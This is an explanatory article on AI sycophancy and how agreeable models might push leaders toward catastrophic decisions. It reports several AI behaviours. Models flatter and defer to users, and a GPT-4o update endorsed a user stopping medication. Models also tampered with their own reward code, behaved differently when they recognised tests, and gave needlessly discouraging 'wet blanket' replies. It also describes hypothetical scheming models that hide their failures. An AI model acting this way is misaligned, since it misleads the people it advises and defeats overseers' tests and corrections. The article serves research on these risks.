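# AI Sycophancy Toward Leaders as a Cause of Catastrophic Decisions

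## The argument that agreeable AI could cause a catastrophe

In AI research, sycophancy is when a model agrees with or praises a user more than the evidence and the user's own information justify. Chatbots do this when they call a weak essay excellent or abandon a correct answer because the user objected. Studies of sycophancy mostly involve ordinary people asking ordinary questions. The worry here is that a model with no fault worse than agreeableness could contribute to a disastrous decision by someone whose choice commits an army, a government, a bank or a large firm.

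Suppose a defence minister already favours an air strike on a missile depot in a neighbouring country and asks a model to assess the plan before the cabinet meets. The model writes a polished case for striking, citing the depot's importance, the neighbour's weak air defences, and precedents in which a limited strike went unanswered. It covers retaliation in a short paragraph near the end. Every sentence may be true, but the model would have written an equally polished case for waiting if the minister's question had shown a preference for it. The minister goes into the meeting more confident, with what looks like independent analysis supporting the strike.

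The case is invented, but people who study war and government take the danger seriously. The political scientist Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warned that AI may repeat leaders' own assumptions back to them "with the authority of objective analysis". *Digital Yes-Men* (2025), an article in the journal *Global Policy*, treats sycophancy as an emerging risk of the systems that militaries use to help with targeting and planning. Liu (2026), in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reported a similar warning from PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper. The newspaper argued that sycophantic models could validate choices commanders had already made and crowd out the alternatives. It expected more strategic miscalculation as generative AI spreads through command, intelligence assessment and wargaming. None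 of these warnings documents a decision that went wrong this way.

### What counts as sycophancy, and as catastrophe

Dictionaries define a sycophant as someone who flatters the powerful for personal gain, but AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive from their definition. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* and found that recent work treats sycophancy as a pattern in a model's output, partly because experimenters can rarely observe intent.

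The standard early definition of sycophancy, from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), is responses that match a user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. All five AI assistants tested in the paper produced such responses across four kinds of writing task. That definition works well when someone knows the correct answer, but nobody knows the correct answer to the minister's question.

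*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader test with three conditions. The user must give a cue, such as a stated belief or a claim to expertise, the response must shift toward that cue, and the reasoning must get worse as a result, for example through an unexamined premise, misplaced certainty or a missing alternative. An answer can meet this test without containing a falsehood. The minister's memo meets all three conditions because the minister stated a preference, the memo followed it, and the memo did not seriously consider waiting.

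The user's opinion can itself be evidence, though. A defence minister, for example, reads secret briefings that may contain information the model lacks. Suppose the model, asked a neutral question, would put the strike's chance of success at 40%, and the minister's inside knowledge is good reason to raise that to 50%. If the model tells the minister 75%, ten points of the rise are justified deference and the other 25 are sycophancy. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal to measure this excess by comparing a model's shift with that of an ideal reasoner who follows the rules of probability. They add that someone still has to decide what the ideal reasoner would have believed. Confirming what a person already thought is therefore not a fault in itself, because sometimes the plan is good, but the minister can't tell from the advice alone whether the confirmation is deserved.

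Four forms of sycophancy matter most for the argument. The simplest is agreeing with a false claim. For example, the minister writes that the neighbour has no long-range missiles, and the model repeats it. Another is dropping a correct answer under pushback. The model rates retaliation as likely, the minister objects without new evidence, and the model then rates it as unlikely. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) call this capitulation in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*. They studied 13 versions of openly available models. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of the versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

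The other two forms are harder to catch. A model can endorse a plan that a candid adviser would question. It can also accept a loaded framing, as when the minister asks how to time the strike and receives ten good paragraphs on timing and none on whether to strike. Much of the research lies elsewhere. Of the 70 papers that Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with open agreement with a user's factual or logical error. Only 16 dealt with answers that favour a user's leaning on a matter of judgment through framing, hedging, selective evidence or omission, which is the closest match to the minister's memo. (Some papers covered both.)

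A good score on one form of sycophancy also does not guarantee a good score on another. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a benchmark that measures how models respond to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures validation and framing when people ask for advice. The same team surveyed 106 specialists and found that 94.3% consider sycophancy a significant problem, though the specialists disagreed widely about which behaviours count as sycophancy.

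A catastrophic error is a decision whose harm is both very large and hard to reverse, such as starting a major war or setting off a financial collapse. A minister who buys the wrong fighter jet may waste billions, but the error is not catastrophic in this sense because a successor can cancel the contract. A government cannot similarly undo a strike that brings a nuclear-armed ally into the fighting.

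### The GPT-4o episode of April 2025

Sycophancy has already appeared in a product that hundreds of millions of people use. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Users soon posted strange exchanges. In some that Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected, ChatGPT praised a deliberately absurd business idea, endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication and, allegedly, supported plans for terrorism. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions for every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

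In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. During training, the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them against several reward signals, and high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. This is similar to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a model toward answers that people prefer, and people often prefer agreement. The update also changed how the model handled users' stored information and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward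 signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment separating the effects of each change.

OpenAI's testing failed to prevent the release of a sycophantic model. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the pre-release evaluations tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead because of the users' positive response. In effect, the company treated approval from people the model was flattering as evidence that the model was good.

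Neither OpenAI nor its critics alleged that GPT-4o was hiding anything. Georgetown Law blamed the company, citing its commercial reasons to please users and its cuts to safety staff and testing time. OpenAI's published rules for its models already included "don't be sycophantic". The episode therefore documents strong sycophancy in a widely used product and has an ordinary explanation. It is weaker evidence about how sycophancy would affect ministers, because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice within days and OpenAI could withdraw it. A well-argued memo that favors what the reader already believes would attract far less attention.

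### The five premises and what would falsify them

The argument from agreeable models to catastrophe rests on five claims:

1. Deployed models confirm users' views beyond what the evidence supports.
2. They do so for experts and leaders too, and on consequential questions.
3. That confirmation changes what leaders believe and what they choose.
4. Some of those choices are catastrophic, and nobody stops them in time.
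5. No step requires the model to have a hidden goal.

Premises 1 to 4 trace the steps from a model's output to a disaster, and the argument fails if any of them is false. Premise 5 applies to the whole sequence and separates this argument from the more familiar fear of scheming, in which an AI deliberately deceives people to advance a hidden goal. The argument concludes only that such a catastrophe could happen. Its likelihood depends on how often each step leads to the next, so the risk could be small even if all five premises are true.

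Testing premise 1 means asking a model the same question with and without the user's opinion. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) did this with 1,302 multiple-choice questions and 22 models. The second version of each question ended with a confident statement in favour of a wrong option, written in the voice of an expert such as an experienced physician. GPT-4 adopted the wrong option 80% of the time and the newer GPT-5 only 4%. Premise 1 would be false if the models people now use showed no unjustified shift of this kind, on plans and judgments as well as on exam questions. Exam questions alone could not settle this, because the same model can score very differently on different forms of sycophancy. *AI is so sycophantic there’s a Reddit channel called ‘AITA’* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that, in response to requests for personal advice, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49% more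 often than other people did.

Premise 2 would fail if the excess agreement disappeared when the user has real expertise or high office, or when a great deal depends on the answer. A model might, for example, challenge a general who proposes an attack more than it challenges a student who proposes an essay topic. If the model instead agreed more with the general, the result would be harder to interpret. Generals usually know more about attacks than students do, so some of the extra agreement is justified deference, and a fair test has to subtract it. The same problem applies to some extent even to the false physicians in *PARROT*, because a model that is unsure of a medical answer has some reason to believe a doctor.

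Premise 3 is about people, so only studies of people can refute it. It fails if leaders who consult an agreeable model end up with the same beliefs and choices as leaders who receive candid advice, or if the agreeable model changes their minds for the better. Candid advice here means advice that would be the same whatever answer the leader hoped for. Experimental results are mixed. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), information selected to fit people's hypotheses made them more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet talking to it made participants' choices converge on average and made them more accurate where a right answer existed. The convergence weakened when the researchers made the model more sycophantic.

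Such results depend on what the sycophantic model is compared with. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, also with one designed to challenge the user. A minister might do better with an agreeable model than with no adviser, but still do worse than with a neutral model. Only the comparison with a neutral model isolates the effect of agreement.

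Premise 4 could be wrong in two ways. Countries and firms might be able to recover from every plan that models wrongly confirm. Or other people might reliably stop the dangerous plans, as when a cabinet votes no or a chief of staff demands a second opinion. In answers to a reporter in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, Bryson (2026) stressed that the more powerful a person is, the more it matters that a surrounding network holds that power to account. A record of such networks catching bad plans that a model had backed would be strong evidence against the premise.

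A run of confirmed plans that ended well would be much weaker evidence. Axelrod and Page, who study human sycophants, consider proposals that usually turn out well but do harm on average, because a small share of the possible outcomes are catastrophic. A single outcome reveals little about the others that were possible, so even afterwards a leader may be unable to tell a sycophant's advice from wise counsel.

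Premise 5 would be false if sycophantic answers served a further goal that the model was hiding, or if only deliberate deception could mislead a government that has other sources of information. The contrast between sycophancy and scheming goes back to a 2021 guest post by Cotra on the blog *Cold Takes*, which compares people training a powerful AI to an eight-year-old heir hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company. Some applicants are "Saints", who want to help. Others are "Schemers", who have their own agendas. "Sycophants" do whatever keeps the child happy in the short term, and can ruin the company without wishing it harm.

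Cotra's sycophant, however, is more alarming than the AI that premise 5 describes. It pursues approval single-mindedly and may lie or tamper with cameras to keep getting it, whereas premise 5 assumes only a habit of agreement left over from training. It is unclear whether that habit would stay so simple. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained to seek approval in simple exchanges later used more strategic ways to obtain reward.

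## How training produces agreement without a hidden goal

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests. In preference training, usually RLHF, people's choices between answers shape the model further. This last stage explains some sycophancy, because people like agreement and the model learns to produce what they like. For years this was the usual explanation, but experiments published in autumn 2026 found that much of the agreement appears before preference training.

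### How a mild preference for agreement grows

*Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. Human annotators first rank answers the chatbot has written. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that it writes high-scoring answers more often. The annotators may get little guidance about what a good answer is. One influential team let its crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. In another experiment, annotators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes.

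Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and each possible answer either agrees with it or corrects it. A common type of reward model assumes that the difference between two answers' scores determines how often raters prefer the first:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

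If raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time, its score must be about 0.4 higher than the other answer's. In the idealised version of RLHF, training then multiplies the probability of every answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so they sum to one. β measures how hard the developers push for reward.

Suppose a model agreed with the false belief 30% of the time before this stage. With β at 1, training raises the odds of agreement by half, so the model agrees 39% of the time. With β at 5, it agrees 76% of the time, even though the raters had only a mild preference for agreement and nobody in the process wanted a model that agrees with falsehoods that often. If the model practically never agreed with the false belief before this stage, training has almost nothing to amplify.

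A majority of raters favouring agreement isn't always enough to make a model sycophantic, because the effect depends on the average strength of their preferences. A few corrections that raters overwhelmingly prefer can outweigh many slight preferences for agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they selected more strongly for high-scoring answers, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. The same training can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

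Some raters may reward agreement with a falsehood because it feels supportive, and others because they share the misconception. One conjecture is that, if shared misconceptions matter much, the bias is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users did with the thumbs-up ratings behind the GPT-4o update.

The main early evidence for the RLHF account came from Sharma and colleagues in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset of human preferences, used GPT-4 to label them on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature raised an answer's chance of being preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature shifted the probability by more than about six percentage points. The raters also favored truthful answers.

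Sharma and colleagues also examined the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the user's mistake usually beat the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher in 45% of cases. Yet optimising against this reward model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so they suspected that earlier stages of training also contributed.

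Later work further weakened the claim about raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated cases where the user was right from cases where the user was wrong, because a rater who prefers agreement with a correct claim is not rewarding sycophancy. In three datasets, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of that preference came from cases where agreement was appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the preference depended on who was rating. Voters on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while annotators from five countries, recruited for a project on diverse values, slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

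Developers increasingly replace human raters with AI judges, which can also cause sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model with 20 such sets of instructions produced inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for instructions that favoured the opposite values. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to cause it. Randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

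### Agreement that appears before preference training

A direct way to find the source of sycophancy is to test a model after each stage of training. Most companies release only the finished model, but a few projects also publish the intermediate versions and the training data. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three such models on SycEval's factual rebuttals, ELEPHANT's requests for advice and the Perez test. The Perez test measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, and a neutral score is 50%. All scores are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic.

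| Benchmark | Model | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
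| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The ELEPHANT scores jumped during supervised fine-tuning. One of the largest late increases, OLMo 3's rise from 81.8 to 93.5 on opinions, came from a final stage that rewards verifiably correct answers rather than answers raters like.

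Yang and colleagues also looked for the cause of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies agreement with the user, checked that strengthening it made the models more sycophantic, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Preference data and fine-tuning data produced it to a similar degree. But the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and in all three model families the four datasets that produced the pattern most strongly were fine-tuning datasets. If fine-tuning data is the source, developers' choice of example answers is more to blame than raters' preferences.

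Raters' preferences can't be fully ruled out as a cause. In all three families, the answers labeled better in the preference data showed more of the sycophantic pattern than those labeled worse. Much of the fine-tuning data also came from larger commercial models that had gone through preference training, so raters' preferences may have reached these small models indirectly. Nobody outside the companies can run the same test on the models that ministers are likely to use.

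Yao and colleagues also compared training stages and found that the results depended on the form of sycophancy. Models with only pretraining already shifted toward a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training gave in to such objections more often. The pretrained models' resistance seems to conflict with the high SycEval scores for pretrained models in the table. This is probably because SycEval's rebuttals escalate to arguments and citations, which a pretrained model may follow like any other text.

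This uncertainty about training stages does little to weaken the argument about leaders. A hidden goal isn't needed to explain agreement learned from raters' approval, and it is even less necessary if the model learned to agree by imitating agreeable text.

### Deference to whatever the prompt asserts

The user may not even be central to sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that when a model adopts a user's false claim, it is treating the claim like any other information in its prompt, but accepting it too readily. They gave four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly. Then they added one sentence endorsing a wrong answer and varied who had supposedly said it.

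The models followed a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool far more often than they followed the user, and they followed the user somewhat more often than they followed a friend or a stranger. They adopted a source's answer more often when the source's stated accuracy was higher. When the user backed one wrong answer and a credible source backed another, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

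In a second experiment, on two small open models, the researchers set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed most to sycophantic answers. The models became less sycophantic and kept their general abilities, but they also became less likely to accept corrections from experts and reference works. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of deference to reliable sources, they found about a third of the same weights, compared with 70–85% when they used new examples of sycophancy. The two behaviours therefore rely partly on the same weights.

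This account best explains agreement with false factual claims. The same paper found no consistent evidence that in-context updating also causes excessive praise for a user's work or validation of a user's moral views. A memo on whether to strike a missile depot mixes facts with judgment, so this mechanism probably explains only part of what goes wrong in it.

### Three models that write the same memo

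Suppose three models each give the defence minister the same memo supporting a military strike. The first has learned to produce text that supports whatever preference the prompt states. The second aims for the minister's approval, and the third flatters the minister to advance a hidden goal. Cotra's *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* calls the second type the "Sycophant" and the third the "Schemer".

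One of Cotra's Sycophants is a financial adviser model that earns approval when customers seem to be getting rich. It might steer them into Ponzi schemes, because the returns look excellent until the money disappears. Cotra's Schemer is a model trained to design drugs that comes to value understanding physics, because that understanding kept helping it earn approval. Later it works out that its trainers want drugs and would change its motivation if they noticed it. It then acts as helpfully as possible until it is free to do otherwise.

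Training can't easily distinguish between these models, since all three earn high reward. Cotra illustrates the problem with a network trained only on red objects of a certain shape. It may learn to recognise the colour when its developers meant the shape, and either rule would score perfectly on the training examples. Cotra also reports that some researchers expect advanced models to act largely out of habit and regard the analogy as too human.

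Behaviour in new situations could distinguish a habit of agreeing from a hidden goal of winning approval. If a minister will never see the answer and a strict examiner will grade it, a model seeking approval has reason to become candid, while a habit triggered by the minister's stated opinion should persist. A model seeking approval might also take extra steps to get it. With access to the ministry's files, it might bury a report that its last recommendation failed, which a habit of agreeing gives no particular reason to expect.

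Any evidence of scheming would come from the direction of a model's advice across many users. If a war would serve its hidden goal, a schemer could encourage the minister who favours the strike and keep trying to persuade the colleague who opposes it, whereas a model with only a habit of agreeing would agree with both. But a schemer might also flatter everyone for months to gain trust, or give impeccable advice whenever it suspected a test. A short experiment can therefore reveal much more about approval-seeking than about scheming.

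Shapira, Cheng and Orgad ran the experiment with the examiner. In one condition, they told the models that the user would see the answer and might respond. In the other, they said that only an independent grader would see it. They told the models in both conditions that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false claim shifted the models toward the wrong answer by a similar amount in both.

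That result could mean that the models ignored the instructions, so the researchers asked them who would receive the answer and what determined the score. They also added a side task with two choices. One earned points only if the user received the response, and the other earned a fixed number of points either way. In two of the four versions, the better choice depended on the audience, which showed whether the models could use that information when it mattered.

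The finding also counts against approval-seeking because the models had answered these questions correctly before the user's claim appeared, and the instructions promised credit only for correct answers. A model trying to get the best score, from any judge, should have ignored the user's claim in both conditions. Deferring despite those instructions looks more like habit or excessive updating. However, the experiment covered only multiple-choice factual questions, and models could behave differently when a user hopes to hear praise for a plan.

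### The objection that approval is itself a goal

Someone could object that premise 5 draws a false distinction. If training rewards approval, the resulting model seeks approval, and seeking something is having a goal. The argument would then depend on a goal, even though it is meant to work without one.

One response is that reward during training made certain answers more likely but doesn't determine what a model ends up pursuing, or whether it pursues anything. The audience experiment suggests that, at least for factual claims, how likely a model is to agree doesn't depend on whether there is anyone to please.

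The argument doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. Premise 5 rules out only a hidden goal, an outcome that a model works toward across situations while concealing it from users or developers. A model that tries to please the minister in each conversation, openly enough that any developer could detect it by changing the minister's stated opinion, has no such goal but could still write the disastrous memo. A search for secret plans could therefore find nothing in a model that is giving dangerous advice.

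The reply does not cover Cotra's lying Sycophants. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* treats schemers as the most frightening kind of model, but he thinks that models which merely seek reward will plausibly try to seize control of the process that gives it out. A model that hides its failures across conversations to protect its ratings has a concealed aim, and a catastrophe it caused would not support premise 5. The argument therefore applies only to habits and mild, visible approval-seeking, and whether those stay mild is an empirical question.

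### Whether sycophancy grows into something worse

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), the best-known experiment on this, Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks with exploitable scoring, starting with one that rewarded agreement with a user's politics and moving on to more serious forms of cheating. In a small fraction of trials, the resulting model rewrote the code that calculated its own reward, which nobody had trained it to do. Training the model not to be sycophantic reduced this behaviour but didn't eliminate it. The study shows that a model trained on this series of tasks can progress to tampering with its reward, but not that training on flattery alone would have the same effect, because the series also included tasks that rewarded outright cheating.

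A later paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reports that training GPT-4o on bad advice in a single domain made it misbehave broadly, while training on good advice in the same domain did not. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, which matters here because a good sycophantic memo is wrong in subtle ways. However, the researchers deliberately generated the bad datasets and did not test sycophancy itself. When they used natural text written by people, broad misbehaviour appeared only if training had left the model slightly incoherent or if the original model was already slightly misaligned. The damage was also easy to undo in at least one case, where 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misbehaviour caused by training on insecure computer code.

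Sycophancy could be an early step toward deliberate deception, but the evidence comes from training designed to bring out such effects. Premise 5 doesn't depend on sycophancy leading to deception.

### Errors that follow the user

A model that agrees out of habit is biased toward whichever side the user has taken, rather than toward one fixed side of a debate, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia point out. A reward model can therefore favour agreement with people who hold opposite views on the same topic, even when the training data covers both sides.

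Suppose a military strike has a 40% chance of success. An AI model tells a minister who favours the strike that the chance is 75%, and tells a colleague who opposes it that the chance is 5%. The two answers average 40%, so a test that pooled them would find no bias, even though both officials received bad advice. If they compared memos, they would notice the problem at once. Two ministers who both favoured the strike would find that their memos matched, and might take this for independent confirmation. Rival governments can receive different errors that push them in the same direction. If each already believes it would win a war, each is told that it would, and both become readier to fight.

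Tailoring a chatbot to its user can strengthen this effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. The average increase was almost identical for high-stakes and medium-stakes questions.

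The user's manner affected the models' answers even without a profile. When users seemed less open to disagreement, the models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time, compared with 14.0% when users seemed very open to it. The users and their messages were synthetic, so these rates don't carry over directly to real conversations. But they suggest that models would raise the fewest objections with leaders who are least willing to hear them.

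Deference to sources can interrupt the pattern. If the minister attaches an intelligence assessment that predicts heavy retaliation, the model may well follow the assessment over the minister, as the models in the source experiment followed the professor over the user. But somebody has to put the assessment into the prompt. An aide who knows what the minister hopes to hear may attach only documents that support the strike, and the model would then defer to those.

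## How sycophantic current models are and what reduces it

Models from the first half of 2026 still agreed with users more than they should, which supports premise 1. But some models did this much more than others, and their ranking depends on the test and even on whether people use the model through its app.

### Scores for the models of 2026

Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, first built a scale and tested it on people. They prepared five levels of reply to accounts of work and personal conflicts, from critical to "hyper-sycophantic" (glorifying the user's view). About 1,000 participants rated the replies from 1 to 7 on six statements, such as "This AI assistant over-validated my perspective." The ratings rose with the intended level of sycophancy.

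Ten models then replied to 20 real conflicts, five times each, and scored all the replies, including each other's, on the six statements. GLM 5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 were the most sycophantic, averaging above 4.3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest, and GPT-5.4 scored in between. The models validated users less in work conflicts than in personal ones, which is mildly reassuring about use in a ministry. But some models also validated users in disputes about tasks, particularly when users presented their own judgment as clearly superior.

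These scores are other AI models' ratings of how validating a reply sounds. Nobody established who was right in the 20 conflicts, so some of the agreement with users may have been justified.

*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) used one measure that avoids this problem. The researchers took 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and presented each conflict to the models twice, once from each side, so a model that cleared both people contradicted itself. A second measure used 1,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and recorded how often the model accepted the writer's framing. The researchers ran both tests through the public apps and through the API, which programmers use to build a model into other software. The table gives the results as percentages.

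| Model | Cleared both sides, API | Cleared both sides, app | Accepted framing, API | Accepted framing, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1 | 20.9 | 63.4 | 58.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1 | 38.3 | 44.9 | 59.9 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4 | 44.6 | 62.8 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3 | 43.0 | 62.0 | 63.1 |

The figures for clearing both sides are more trustworthy than those for accepted framing, which GPT-4o judged. When two people checked 100 of its judgments, one found accepted framing in 31% of the replies and the other in 36%, while GPT-4o had found it in 53%.

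Three of the four models cleared both sides about twice as often in the app as through the API, and DeepSeek did the reverse. The study can't show why, though companies add their own instructions to their apps, often to make them warmer. Almost all research on sycophancy uses the API, so published rates may understate how much sycophancy the public encounters. A defence ministry might well use neither version. It could run a model inside its own software with its own instructions, and this table doesn't measure how sycophantic that system would be.

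Sycophancy seems less common in real conversations, at least for one company. Anthropic ran an automatic classifier over conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage that the software developer Willison (2026) quotes, the classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

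Premise 1 therefore holds for everyday advice, though more strongly for some models than others. None of these studies tested how models assess military or financial plans.

### Why quizzes and advice tests disagree

On the exam questions in *PARROT*, GPT-5 adopted a false expert's answer only 4% of the time. ChatGPT-5.3, a later model from the same company, accepted the user's framing in 93% of the advice posts when used in the app. Even if GPT-4o overcounted, the gap is too large to be explained by scoring error alone.

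*ELEPHANT* (2025), the paper behind the advice test, partly explains this. A factual test needs a stated belief and a correct answer to compare it with, and requests for advice often contain neither. Someone who asks how to approach a difficult coworker hasn't stated an opinion that a factual test could score, but a model that replies with tactics has accepted that the coworker is the difficult one. Similarly, a model that tells a minister the best week to strike has accepted the decision to strike.

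Knowing the answer to a factual question helps a model resist a user's incorrect opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 open models on about 42,000 factual questions, asking each question with no user opinion, with a correct one, and with an incorrect one. Every model was most accurate when the user's opinion was correct and least accurate when it was incorrect, but larger models gave in to incorrect opinions less often. Accuracy on such questions should keep improving as models learn more. There is less reason to expect the same improvement on whether a military strike is wise, because factual knowledge alone can't settle that question.

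Advice tests can instead overcount sycophancy by including ordinary politeness, as Klem and Peters acknowledge, because a reply may soften its criticism and still deliver it. A minister needs to know whether the memo included the objection at all, and neither kind of test measures that well.

### Will developers train the problem away?

Developers are working to reduce sycophancy, so premise 1 could soon be out of date. On *PARROT*, GPT-5 was far harder to mislead than GPT-4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy is "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, which already had the lowest score in Yu and Rau's comparison.

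Companies also have a commercial reason to fix overt flattery. Yu and Rau's participants trusted a mildly supportive reply more than a critical one, but their trust fell when the reply became flattering, especially in work scenarios. This gives companies less reason to fix a memo that leaves out half the case without flattering anyone.

Some training methods target sycophancy directly. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) was an early report that subtracting a sycophancy penalty from the reward makes answers less sycophantic. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) builds the reward from separate scores for named behaviours, so that developers can see how much each behaviour counts. One reward was based on the preferences of a model following Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles discourage sycophancy, but the reward still favoured it. When the researchers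 penalised sycophancy more heavily, ratings of a text depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This worked in three models and carried over to kinds of text excluded from training.

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives a reason to doubt that such fixes will be enough. It assumes that a company wants its model to look reliable and that users check surprising answers more often. Shading answers toward what the user already believes then protects the model's reputation, because those answers are checked less. This incentive doesn't depend on rewarding agreement, so removing such rewards from training would leave it in place. Checking every answer equally doesn't make the model honest either, because it then does better by exaggerating. The paper analyses an idealised company mathematically, and how far real training responds to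 users' checks is an open question.

Developers' scores may also overstate how well models resist sycophancy outside tests. Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5's internal activity appears to distinguish tests from real use most of the time. The company has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but a model that recognises a sycophancy test could be less sycophantic in it than when advising a minister.

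### The cost of ignoring the user

Sonnet 5 became less sycophantic but gave slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. This is a mild over-correction. In a more serious one, a model stops agreeing with users who are right.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth et al., 2026) measured sycophancy in five reward models. The test used only questions on which a reward model preferred the right answer when no user gave an opinion. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models switched to it between 24% and 63% of the time.

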